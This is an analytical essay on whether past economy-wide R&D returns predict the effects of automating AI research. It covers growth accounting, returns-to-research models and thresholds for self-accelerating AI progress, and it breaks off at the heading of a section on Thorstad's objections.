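# Whether economy-wide R&amp;D is the right reference class for AI research that improves AI

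## The argument from R&D's small share of growth

Research and development (R&D) is organised work that adds to knowledge in order to create or improve products. Economists use decades of government data on R&D spending to estimate how much of a country's growth comes from research, and their estimates are small. The leading AI companies already use their own systems to speed up AI research, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Forecasters disagree about what would happen if AI took over all of that research. Some expect AI progress to speed up sharply and raise growth in the rest of the economy. Others cite the small estimates for R&D and expect automating research to matter less than automating ordinary jobs.

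The second group reasons from a reference class, which is a group of past cases whose record helps to predict a new one. Someone estimating how long a new kitchen will take can add up the steps in the builder's plan, or can ask how long the last thirty kitchens in the neighbourhood took. The neighbours' record is often the better guide, because plans leave out whatever goes wrong. Choosing the group is difficult because the same kitchen is also a job by this particular builder and a job in a hundred-year-old house, and those records may give different answers. Poor choices are easy to make in forecasts about AI. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, discusses people who estimate how fast an AI-run economy could grow from the growth of biological populations, such as fruit flies, which can double in days. It calls such evidence weak and "prone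 to reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. Economy-wide R&D is a far more serious candidate than fruit flies, since AI research is a kind of research and the record covers decades.

### Growth accounting

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when workers get more machines, buildings and other capital, which economists call capital deepening. It also rises when an economy produces more from the same hours and capital. Economists call this second source total factor productivity (TFP) and measure it as the part of output growth that neither extra labour nor extra capital explains.

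Suppose that in one year an economy's output grows by 3 per cent, its hours worked by 1 per cent and its capital by 3.5 per cent. Output per hour has then risen by about 2 per cent, and capital per hour by about 2.5 per cent. To find how much of the 2 points came from the capital, an economist weights capital's growth by its share of total costs, say 40 per cent, and gets 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 point. The other point matches no measured input, so it goes down as TFP growth:

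labour productivity growth = (capital's cost share × growth of capital per hour) + TFP growth

2.0 = (0.4 × 2.5) + 1.0

US accounts are similar, but they add a term for changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), labour productivity in private business outside farming grew by 2.0 per cent a year from 1987 to 2024. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points, changes in the workforce 0.3 and TFP 0.9. (The parts add up to 2.1 because of rounding.) TFP growth reflects new technology, but also better management, economies of scale and the movement of workers and money from worse firms to better ones, so formal research can account for only some of it.

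### Erdil and Barnett's estimate

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett based the best-known version of the argument on these accounts in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). The essay appeared in a newsletter series that presents its authors' views, not necessarily the institute's, and was one of the series' most-read pieces of the year (Epoch AI, *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, 2025). It argues against Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had all described scientific research as a main route, or the main route, by which AI would benefit the world.

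Erdil and Barnett think that a technology that could automate all R&D, and that people used for nothing else, would add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. But they deny that R&D would be the most valuable use of such a technology. They think broad automation could make the economy grow ten times faster than it does now, or more, because a larger economy can reinvest its output in more capital and learn more by doing.

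Their estimate of R&D's contribution to growth starts from the Bureau's figures for 1988 to 2022, when US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year and TFP by about 0.8 per cent. The Bureau attributes 0.2 percentage points a year to R&D financed by private firms. For public R&D, they use a study of how productivity changed after large changes in the research budgets of five US federal agencies since the Second World War. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) attributed a quarter of business-sector TFP growth to government-funded research. A quarter of 0.8 is 0.2, so public R&D adds another 0.2 points a year.

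| Points of US growth a year | 1988–2022, as in the essay | 1987–2024, newer official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Capital deepening | about half of the above | 0.9 |
| TFP | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Private R&D, inside TFP | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Private R&D, inside capital deepening | not counted | 0.1 |
| Public R&D, inside TFP | about 0.2 | no figure |

R&D contributes 0.4 points in total, which is half of TFP growth and about a fifth of labour productivity growth. The essay relies on the second ratio, which is reasonable because its subject is growth as a whole and capital deepening is a large part of growth.

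US spending is consistent with this result. If capital deepening accounts for half of productivity growth and private R&D for a tenth, and both run into diminishing returns at the same rate, then investors should put about five times as much money into capital as into R&D. They invest about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in R&D.

An elasticity is the percentage change in output when one input rises by one per cent. For labour in the US economy it is about 0.6, so 10 per cent more labour yields about 6 per cent more output. Erdil and Barnett think the elasticity for R&D is probably about five times smaller, so 10 per cent more R&D would yield a little over 1 per cent more output. The US also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett's rule of thumb is that automating whatever the economy spends the most on creates the most economic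 value, which favours automating ordinary work over R&D. They add that private incentives also favour automating ordinary work, because most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that paid for it.

One objection is that the accounts understate research's contribution. Firms may spend too little on R&D because rivals get so much of the gain, and duplicated work may make extra spending look less productive than the knowledge itself is. Erdil and Barnett grant this possibility but doubt that it could make R&D the main source of TFP growth, given how much TFP varies between places and periods for other reasons. They also consider the most generous assumption, used in a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, that research is the only source of TFP growth. Even then, they calculate an elasticity for R&D of about 0.3, the same as for capital and half that for labour.

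### What the official 0.2 counts

The Bureau's figure is narrower than "the contribution of R&D" suggests, because it covers only the spillovers from research that private firms finance. Spillovers are the gains that reach firms other than the one that paid, as when a drug company studies a rival's new medicine and develops a better one from it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) explains that the figure leaves out the paying firm's own gain because adding it to TFP would count it twice. Researchers' wages and laboratories are already among the measured inputs of labour and capital, and in equilibrium those inputs cost about as much as the resulting technology is worth to the firm.

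To estimate spillovers, the Bureau's statisticians add up past R&D spending, less depreciation, into a stock. They multiply the year's growth in that stock by an assumed rate of return, then divide by the previous year's output. In 2002, according to the Bureau's tables for the whole economy, *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* (2018), the private stock grew by about $103 billion in 2009 prices. At the assumed return of 30 per cent, that growth gives $31 billion of extra output, and the tables put the contribution at 0.23 per cent. The 0.2 figure therefore depends partly on the assumed return. The 30 per cent comes from a large body of studies of firms, industries and single research projects, but a return twice as high would double the result.

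The return on public research is less certain. The Bureau's 2012 note relies mainly on a single study of sixteen countries, which suggested that public research earns about the same return as private. Because much university and government research has no commercial aim, the note uses a more cautious figure of 10 per cent. On that basis the tables attribute 0.14 points a year to private R&D from 1987 to 2016 and 0.05 to public R&D, for a total of 0.18 after rounding. This is less than half the 0.4 in the essay. Raising the public return to 30 per cent would triple the public part and bring the total to about 0.3.

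Fieldhouse and Mertens, by contrast, find very high returns to non-defence government research. In their December 2025 revision, they estimate returns of 140 to 210 percent, down from 150 to 300 percent in the 2023 version, and lower the share of TFP growth they attribute to government research from a quarter to a fifth. Using the newer share would reduce Erdil and Barnett's total from 0.40 to 0.36, which does not change the argument.

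A correction in the other direction matters slightly more. National accounts now treat R&D as an investment, so the gain to the firm that did the research appears under capital deepening, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 0.1 points a year. Adding that to the private spillovers and to the fifth of TFP growth attributed to public research brings R&D's contribution to about 0.5 points out of 2.0, or a quarter. The plausible range on these accounts is therefore roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points a year. A 1986 Bureau of Labor Statistics study found a contribution of the same order of magnitude, putting the direct contribution of R&D to postwar productivity growth at between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent a year. "A fifth" is a fair summary, with wide margins, and no revision so far makes formal R&D the main source of measured growth.

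### The premises

Written out step by step, the argument looks like this:

1. Formal R&D has contributed little to past growth, about a fifth of the rise in US labour productivity since 1988.
2. AI research is a kind of R&D.
3. Nothing about AI, or about AI research, reverses the pattern.
4. So most of AI's economic value will come from automating work broadly, and only a small part from automating R&D.

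The first premise is accurate as a statement about the accounts. The second is true almost by definition, since the official statistics count the software research that firms do for themselves as R&D. But the average for a category can be a bad guide to part of it, as the average speed of dogs is to the speed of greyhounds. The second premise therefore justifies making the comparison but doesn't establish how much weight to give it.

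The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, as Erdil and Barnett recognize. After the growth figures, they write that "we need a compelling reason to be convinced that AI will reverse this pattern", and they spend much of the rest of the essay on the two reasons people usually offer. The first is that R&D jobs might be easier for AI than other jobs, so AI would automate them first. Erdil and Barnett answer that research takes a wide range of skills, and that AI with all of them could already do most other work. The second reason is specific to AI research. AI systems that write better AI software could set off a self-reinforcing acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, called a software intelligence explosion. Erdil and Barnett would consider this about as likely as not if research needed only researchers' effort. But they think research also needs computing power for experiments,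 which better software cannot supply, and they conclude that the explosion is unlikely by default. They acknowledge that the evidence is poor and that AI research might turn out to be an unusual part of the economy.

The evidence for this second argument comes from estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find in software and how easily labour and capital replace each other in other industries, not from the 0.4 points. Showing that shares of past growth predict nothing would not refute it. Nor would showing that AI research can do without more chips refute the comparison between what the country pays for labour and what it pays for research. People who quote the one-fifth figure as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion are therefore relying on the wrong half of the essay. The growth share does give a starting point, though. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&amp;D*, a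 sympathetic critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it a "(maybe weak) prior".

### Three questions in one dispute

People in this dispute are partly arguing about different questions. The conclusion in the fourth step is about where AI's economic value will come from, and the evidence on that is measured in money, as wages, output and what customers pay. AI sales are already growing at a rate with few precedents. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimate that OpenAI's annualized revenue went from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, and that Anthropic's went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Revenue leaves out AI's value to the laboratories that build it, because they don't charge themselves for research their own models do. Money is also a poor measure of some of the benefits that the three executives had in mind.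 One commenter under the forum reply objects that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to humanity than it would add to the economy.

How fast AI itself improves is a separate question, and it is measured in capability, or in the computation that a given capability takes. AI could become much better in a year without much effect on that year's GDP, if the improvement stayed inside a few companies or if other firms took time to adopt it. Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter calls it "quite plausible" that AI systems would get very much better, very quickly, once AI did all AI research. It also doubts that anyone knows whether such systems could then build radically new technologies within a couple of years, and warns that GDP may be a poor guide to when any particular technology will arrive. CSET found no expert consensus on whether continued automation of AI research would more likely bring acceleration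 or a plateau. It noted that new data might not settle the matter, because the experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

The forum critic accepts that broad automation might contribute more to growth, but still thinks that R&D could be "more important strategically". A country that automated research in AI, chip design, cyber operations and military technology would gain more national power than one that automated its shops and offices, and rivalry would push governments to automate that research first. Shares of GDP are a poor guide to strategic importance, as the Manhattan Project shows, since it took up a small part of the American war economy.

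Someone can consistently believe that AI will improve explosively once it does its own research, that most of the resulting income will come years later from ordinary work across the economy, and that whoever has the best systems in the meantime will gain the most power. That person would accept the fourth step but reject nearly everything people take it to imply about AI research. To get from "R&D has been a small part of growth" to "automated AI research will not speed up AI very much", one must also assume that AI research turns effort into progress in about the same way as other R&D.

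The reply is that this argument does not apply to AI research, which differs in kind from other R&D because a better AI system can itself do AI research, while a better aspirin cannot do pharmacology. Whether economy-wide R&D is the right reference class depends on whether this difference is strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns, the need for computing power and the other things that have held research back elsewhere.

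## What a share of past growth can and cannot predict

A farmer who gives his field the same amount of water every year will find that water explains none of the growth in his harvest. He would be wrong to conclude that more water would do nothing. The share of growth that a factor explains depends on how strongly output responds to it, and also on how much of it people added during the period. Growth accountants combine the two in one line:

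contribution to growth = elasticity × growth of the input

R&D's contribution of 0.4 percentage points a year could come from an elasticity of 0.1 with research effort growing by 4 per cent a year, or from an elasticity of 0.4 with research effort growing by 1 per cent. The growth accounts would look the same in both cases, but tripling the country's research would eventually raise output by about 12 per cent in the first case and 55 per cent in the second.

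R&D's measured contribution to growth can change a lot for reasons unrelated to how well research works. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series on research capital per hour worked, R&D contributed 0.6 percentage points to labour productivity growth in 2020, nothing in 2021 and 0.3 in both 2023 and 2024. The contribution probably fell in 2021 because hours worked had dropped steeply in the pandemic and then recovered, so research capital per hour rose sharply and then stayed flat.

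### Weak returns or slow growth in research

Slow growth in research effort does not explain why research contributed little to American economic growth over the long run. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D, by the earnings of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3 per cent a year, while TFP growth fell. Since effort grew quickly and its contribution stayed small, the average response of TFP to research must be weak, which supports Erdil and Barnett.

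Bloom and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

growth rate of A = α × S ÷ A^β

A is the level of productivity, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Steady growth then requires ever more researchers, and the long-run growth rate of productivity is the growth rate of S divided by β. Their estimate of β for the whole economy is 3.4. Its inverse, about 0.3, is the elasticity that Erdil and Barnett derive from the published version, Bloom and colleagues (2020), as their most generous case.

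With an elasticity of 0.3, research effort that grows by 4 per cent a year yields productivity growth of 1.2 per cent a year. If a country triples its research once and then lets it grow at the old pace, productivity ends up 39 per cent higher than it would have been (3^0.3 = 1.39). In the equation, growth jumps from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent in the first year, then declines as the easier ideas run out. After ten years it is down to about 2.2 per cent, and productivity is about 16 per cent above its old path. The same elasticity is therefore compatible with modest past growth and with a large effect from a sudden, large increase in research, which automation might bring.

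Falling research productivity can also mislead, because it depends on how fast research effort grows as well as on how steeply returns diminish. Doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and research productivity has fallen faster in this field than in the economy as a whole. Yet chips had the mildest diminishing returns of any case Bloom and colleagues measured, with a β of 0.2, so one per cent more research eventually raises density by about 5 per cent. Research productivity fell quickly because companies added researchers so quickly. Chip density is not GDP, so the 5 and the 0.3 are not comparable measures of economic value. But the 5 does show that one field of R&D can respond to effort far more strongly than the average.

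The share also depends on how an economist treats capital. Companies buy machines partly because new technology has made them worth buying, but the official accounts count all the resulting growth as capital deepening. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) instead measures capital relative to output, so it attributes growth from capital that only keeps pace with output to whatever made output grow. Using the same identity (1.61 per cent growth in ideas = 0.38 × 4.2 per cent growth in researchers), the paper attributes 58 per cent of the growth in US output per hour between 1950 and 2007 to the rising proportion of workers who do research.

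Erdil and Barnett's figure is 20 per cent. Part of the gap arises because Fernald and Jones assume that research accounts for everything capital and education leave unexplained, so their 0.38 is the number needed to make the sum add up. Fernald and Jones's treatment of capital is easier to defend. Applying it to Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 points, with a capital share of 40 per cent, gives 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.7 points, roughly a third of labour productivity growth.

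Jones, who worked on both of these papers, gives an extreme example of a factor whose small share of past growth understates its importance. In his model, only population growth can keep an economy growing in the long run, because the number of researchers cannot outgrow the number of people for ever. Yet population growth accounts for only about 20 per cent of US growth since 1950.

### The same workers in two uses

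Erdil and Barnett cite a fivefold gap in elasticity and a twentyfold gap in spending as reasons to automate ordinary work rather than research. But if the supply of AI workers is limited, the gap in spending is a reason to automate research. Elasticities compare equal percentage increases, and one per cent more labour takes twenty times as many workers as one per cent more research labour. The increase in research labour therefore produces a fifth of the response with a twentieth of the workers, or about four times as much output per added worker.

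The figures in the Epoch AI essay allow a rough comparison of equal numbers of workers, which the essay itself does not make. Suppose AI workers can do any job as well as the people who now hold it, and their number equals 5 per cent of the human workforce, counted by wages. Spread across the economy, they raise output by about 3 per cent (1.05^0.6 = 1.03). If they all do research, they double the country's research labour, and at an elasticity of 0.12 output ends up about 9 per cent higher (2^0.12 = 1.09).

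The same formulas work for larger numbers, and for a mixture that puts each AI worker where it adds most:

| AI workers, as % of human workforce | Output gain, all in ordinary work | Long-run gain, all in research | Long-run gain, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 9% | 9% |
| 25 | 14% | 24% | 25% |
| 75 | 40% | 39% | 58% |
| 100 | 52% | 44% | 74% |
| 900 | 298% | 87% | 445% |

Putting all AI workers into research and putting them all into ordinary work are equally valuable when AI workers number about three quarters of the human workforce. Beyond that, ordinary work is more valuable by a growing margin, because research runs into diminishing returns much sooner. In the best mixture, all AI workers do research until they equal about 15 per cent of the workforce, after which five out of every six additional ones should do ordinary work. So Erdil and Barnett are right about an economy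 that AI has largely automated, but their own numbers suggest they are probably wrong about the most valuable use of the first few million AI workers.

Companies might still prefer ordinary work, since others get most of the gain from their research.

These sums are crude, partly because they leave out delay. AI workers in ordinary jobs raise output as soon as they start, while research raises it over years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the benefits to other firms typically take longer than those to the firm that funded the research. If research follows the equation above, with effort growing by 4 per cent a year, doubling that effort takes about eight years to raise output by the 3 per cent that ordinary work would have added at once.

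The 0.12 describes all R&D spending, which pays for laboratories and equipment as well as researchers. If researchers' wages account for half of the effect, doubling the number of researchers without doubling their laboratories and equipment raises output by about 4 per cent instead of 9, and the break-even point drops from three quarters of the workforce to about 15 per cent.

If the accounts understate spillovers, however, the true elasticity is higher. At a generous 0.3, doubling research raises output by 23 per cent, and ordinary work does not catch up until AI workers outnumber people by 18 to one. The break-even point therefore lies between a seventh of the workforce and eighteen times the workforce, depending on assumptions that nobody has established. The advantage of research for the first AI workers is more robust because it holds in both cases, though halving the elasticity cuts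 it from a factor of four to a factor of two.

The elasticities may not hold for changes this large. Economists estimate them from inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, but the lower rows of the table multiply research labour by 16, 21 and 181. At that scale, many researchers would duplicate one another's work or wait for the same instruments.

### What broad automation adds

A comparison with a fixed number of workers cannot account for Erdil and Barnett's point about reinvestment in capital. At a modest scale, reinvestment does not change the comparison, because extra output attracts extra capital whether it comes from ordinary work or research. With a capital share of 40 per cent, the 3 per cent from ordinary work eventually becomes 5 per cent, the 9 per cent from research becomes 15 per cent, and the break-even point stays the same.

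Once machines can do all the work of making more machines, the number of AI workers depends on how much the economy invests, and each year's output funds a larger workforce the next year. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models of this case and finds that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. The effects of automating R&D alone are less certain. Growth could speed up if many automated researchers can work usefully in parallel, or it could stay limited if something else holds research back.

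In one of their examples, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. Capital receives about a third of income today, so one point of technological progress produces about 1.5 points of growth. If machines replaced all labour and only land and other natural resources, with 5 per cent of income, remained scarce, the same point would produce 20. That roughly thirteenfold increase is close to Erdil and Barnett's guess that growth could speed up tenfold or more. It also means that technological progress would matter more after production had been automated.

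Erdil and Barnett accept that technology is important, but they deny that formal research is its main source. Experiments need buildings, instruments and electricity. A new battery becomes useful only after somebody has built the factory, trained the installers and learned to make the batteries cheaply by making many of them, which economists call learning by doing. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect that even after AI can do all research, it will speed up science and technology mainly by doing other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments rely on.

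This is plausible for batteries and drugs, where most of the cost and time goes into things other than thinking. It is less convincing as a way of dividing up credit. If a result requires both a discovery and a factory, all of it could be attributed to either one, and the growth accounts cannot settle how much is due to the researchers. Research and output also increase each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which higher output finances more research. In the 5 per cent case this link is weak, because an economy 3 per cent larger that spends the same proportion on research gains only about another 0.4 per cent. In an economy several times larger, it makes little sense to compare research with ordinary work as if they were separate options.

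### Output and power

All of these comparisons measure value by output, but the argument that research in a few strategic fields matters more for national power rests on a difference between wealth and military strength. Economic growth in one country usually benefits others, and a country with slightly lower output is only slightly poorer. In cyber operations or missile defence, a system that is slightly behind may not work at all against a particular opponent.

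Strategic importance is a good reason to expect early automation of some research, but a weak reason to expect that research to produce most of AI's economic value. Armed forces need large quantities of ammunition, ships and electricity, so over a long rivalry the larger economy tends to regain the advantage that research gave its opponent. Rivals also copy each other's advances. Finally, the argument from strategic importance assumes that governments will decide where AI workers go, but at present companies decide, mostly according to what customers pay.

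The arithmetic above fits AI research worse than it fits other strategic fields. Each row of the table sets the number and ability of AI workers in advance, but AI research can increase both.

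## Research that improves its own researchers

The idea that machines could take over improving machines is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpassed even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one than people could. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

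Everything before the word "unquestionably" is hard to dispute, but an explosion requires more. Each new machine has to design a better one, this has to continue for many steps, and the steps must not become too small or too slow. If the first redesign improved the machine by 10 per cent, the next by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5 per cent and so on, the improvements could continue for ever without making the machine more than about 21 per cent better than the original.

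The claim that AI research differs in kind from other R&D is narrower than Good's. When an AI company uses a more efficient system to help develop its successor, the discovery that made the system more efficient increases the company's research effort, even if the company hires nobody and buys no chips. Research effort in other fields comes from hiring and spending, whereas in AI some of it comes from the research itself, and perhaps one day all of it will.

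### Technologies that already feed back

Using a technology to make more of the same technology is very common. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the equipment for building more railways, and programmers use software to write software. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, gave these examples in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026. He calls this weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. He contrasts it with strong recursion, in which a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. As far as anyone knows, no technology has ever done that. Ball thinks that even people have not, since each generation passes on its knowledge but does not design its children's brains.

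Ball uses the distinction to argue that governments should not ban using AI in AI research merely because weak recursion is under way, though he wants laws that keep people in control of AI development. His employer would lose a great deal from such a ban, so the distinction is worth checking.

Cheaper iron lowers the cost of making more iron, but only slightly. Suppose iron tools account for 5 per cent of the cost of making iron, and a discovery makes iron 10 per cent cheaper. The cheaper tools lower the cost by roughly another 0.5 per cent. That saving makes the tools cheaper again, which takes off another 0.025 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 10.5 per cent.

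Computers look like a harder case because each generation of chips helps to design the next. Engineers need software that runs on earlier chips to lay out a modern one. But for decades chip density doubled at a steady rate of about once every two years, and companies had to keep adding researchers to maintain that rate.

The distinction is less useful as a guide to speed, because it sorts technologies by who plans and carries out the work. Ball himself thinks weak recursion could improve AI faster over the next year or so than ever before. Progress could also become very slow in a system that designed its successors entirely alone, if each successor were much harder to improve than the last.

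The closest precedent for research that produces researchers is probably the human population. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years the world's population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size, as Toby Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In Kremer's model, more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. This is the same kind of feedback loop that people now claim for AI. The ancient population figures are rough estimates, but the model explains why growth sped up over a long time.

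It also shows how such a loop can end. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) describes a 1960 model that extended the curve and predicted an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations instead projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion around 2100. Technology kept improving, but richer parents had fewer children, so better technology no longer added inventors at the old rate. AI would be the first case of research adding researchers in which owners could copy the researchers in minutes, and in which each round of the loop might take months instead of generations.

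### The Jones model

Economists analyse loops like these with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. It is a more general form of the equation that Bloom and colleagues used to show ideas getting harder to find:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI it stands for algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a given capability takes less computation. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time. The exponent λ measures how well research divides among many workers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. At λ = 0.5 they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β, as before, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

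growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

More researchers raise the growth rate, and past discoveries lower it. Suppose the number of researchers grows by n per cent a year. The top of the fraction then grows by λ × n per cent, and the bottom by β times the growth rate of A. Growth is steady when the two match:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × n

The ratio λ/β, called r or the returns to research, is the number of times A eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. For the US economy as a whole, r is the elasticity of about 0.3 from Bloom and colleagues' figures. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress continues but keeps slowing. R&D usually works this way, so it needs a growing supply of researchers from outside to keep a steady pace.

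Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. If a discovery halves the computation that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. So L = C × A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = C^λ × A^(λ−β)

The number of researchers now depends on the technology they are improving. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is larger than β, so r is above 1, progress speeds up without outside help. Ord's version of this condition is that the exponent 1 + λ − β must be greater than 1.

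The table shows what this means if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Fourth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 months | 64 years | 1.3 million years |
| 0.7 | 8 months | 15 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 4 months | 2 months | 20 months |

At r = 0.3, each doubling takes five times as long as the last, and the loop is useless after the first few. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. At r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes 6 months, the next four take 4.2, 3, 2.1 and 1.5 months, and the total never passes about 20 months no matter how many doublings follow. Taken literally, the equation implies infinite efficiency within two years. That is impossible, so the equation must stop holding before then, when something it leaves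 out begins to limit progress.

r determines whether progress speeds up, but r and λ both affect how sharply. If λ were 0.5 and r still 2, each doubling would take 0.84 times as long as the last, and the series would converge in 38 months instead of 20.

The first row matters most for the comparison with economy-wide R&D. If AI research has about the same returns as American research in general, AI progress should eventually slow down even after AI has taken over every research job. It might speed up for a while first, because automation could suddenly multiply the number of researchers. The loop alone doesn't invalidate the comparison, but it changes the number to compare from R&D's share of growth to r.

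Chips show how much that number can vary. Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 for chip density gives an r of 5 if λ is 1, far above the threshold. Ord describes a 1985 thought experiment in which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff asked what would happen if AI did the work that keeps chips improving. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI researchers would then run twice as fast, so the second would take one year and the third half a year. The infinite series of doublings would be complete after four years. Solomonoff's calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of the work. With β at 0.2, each doubling takes 0.57 times as long as the last, and the series takes about four years and eight months. Ord doubts this could happen in practice, because chips need ever more capital, run into physical limits and take time to manufacture.

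The real chip industry did not speed up in this way, even while it was far from those limits. Its returns to research were high, but people did the research, and faster chips did not add more researchers. So Good's successors point to a real difference in structure, and it can matter a great deal in a field where r is high.

### The general condition

Arguments about self-improving AI often use one term for several different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates four. A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, which is true of most technologies and has long been true of AI. R&D is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, whether or not companies have replaced the researchers. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI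 can speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. An intelligence explosion, in their strict sense, means that capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. Good inferred an explosion directly from automatable research, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent it.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration covers many models besides Jones's. It depends on how much researchers' monthly improvements to algorithmic efficiency would rise if efficiency were 1 per cent higher. A rise of more than 1 per cent means that the improvements grow faster than efficiency itself, so its growth rate rises. If the rise is exactly 1 per cent, growth is steady, and if it is less, growth slows.

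Efficiency can affect new improvements by more than one route. To find the strength of a route, one multiplies the elasticities of its steps, and then one adds up the routes. The simplest version has two:

(1 − β) + (response of new improvements to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of the next, which is present in every field of R&D. In farming, chipmaking and other traditional industries, it is well below 1. The second term is the effect past discoveries have by improving the AI researchers. In the Jones model with AI doing all the research, it equals λ. With λ at 1, the two terms add up to 1.5 when r is 2 and −1.3 when r is 0.3, so the economy's average returns are far from enough.

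Better AI can also earn money to buy more chips and data, which adds further routes. Several weak routes may then pass the threshold together. But these gains depend on buying chips, so they are not part of a software intelligence explosion.

The same condition shows what Ball's distinction leaves out. Suppose AI does some of the research and people do the rest, so that 1 per cent more AI researchers add less than 1 per cent to total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result from economics here: if a company spends its budget efficiently, the response equals the share of the budget that goes on that input. If AI labour takes a share s of the research budget, and the number of AI researchers rises in step with efficiency, the condition becomes:

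r × s > 1

At r = 2, progress accelerates by itself once AI's share of research effort, s, exceeds one half. At r = 1.2, the share must exceed five sixths. Below r = 1, even complete automation is not enough. Weak recursion mostly corresponds to a low s, as with the tools in the iron example, and strong recursion to an s close to 1, with a continuous range between them. Whether a loop accelerates depends on r as well as s. This arithmetic also assumes that s stays the same as AI labour becomes abundant, but it may fall if AI researchers end up waiting for people or computing power.

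Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a very similar threshold by treating improvements somewhat like infections. He starts with how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research. He multiplies this by the fraction of the gain that survives testing, training and the other steps between an idea and a finished successor, then divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the result is above 1, each improvement leads to later improvements that total more than its own size, and if it is below 1, the effects die out.

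Observers can therefore infer very little about the loop from rapid progress. In Burtsev's model, extra money, chips or staff speed up the gains and the growing difficulty equally, so a company can advance very quickly while staying below the threshold. It can also cross the threshold without anybody noticing. If the number were 1.1 and a development cycle took six months, the extra progress due to the loop would take more than three and a half years to double, however much the company spent. Burtsev also finds that a group of companies can cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. If each of two laboratories gets 0.8 from its own improvements and 0.3 from its rival's, the pair is at 1.1.

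Autonomy matters less in Burtsev's account than in Ball's. A laboratory whose staff quickly check and adopt the AI's work may have a stronger loop than one whose AI works alone but produces results that fail in testing. Although strong recursion is a good description of what people fear about losing control of AI, it is a poor test of whether progress will accelerate.

AI research therefore has a route to improving its own researchers that other R&D mostly lacks. Whether this structural difference makes progress accelerate depends on the size of a few numbers, which nobody can deduce from the structure alone. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration currently puts the feedback loop below the threshold for acceleration, though the loop is probably getting stronger.

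### Thorstad's objections

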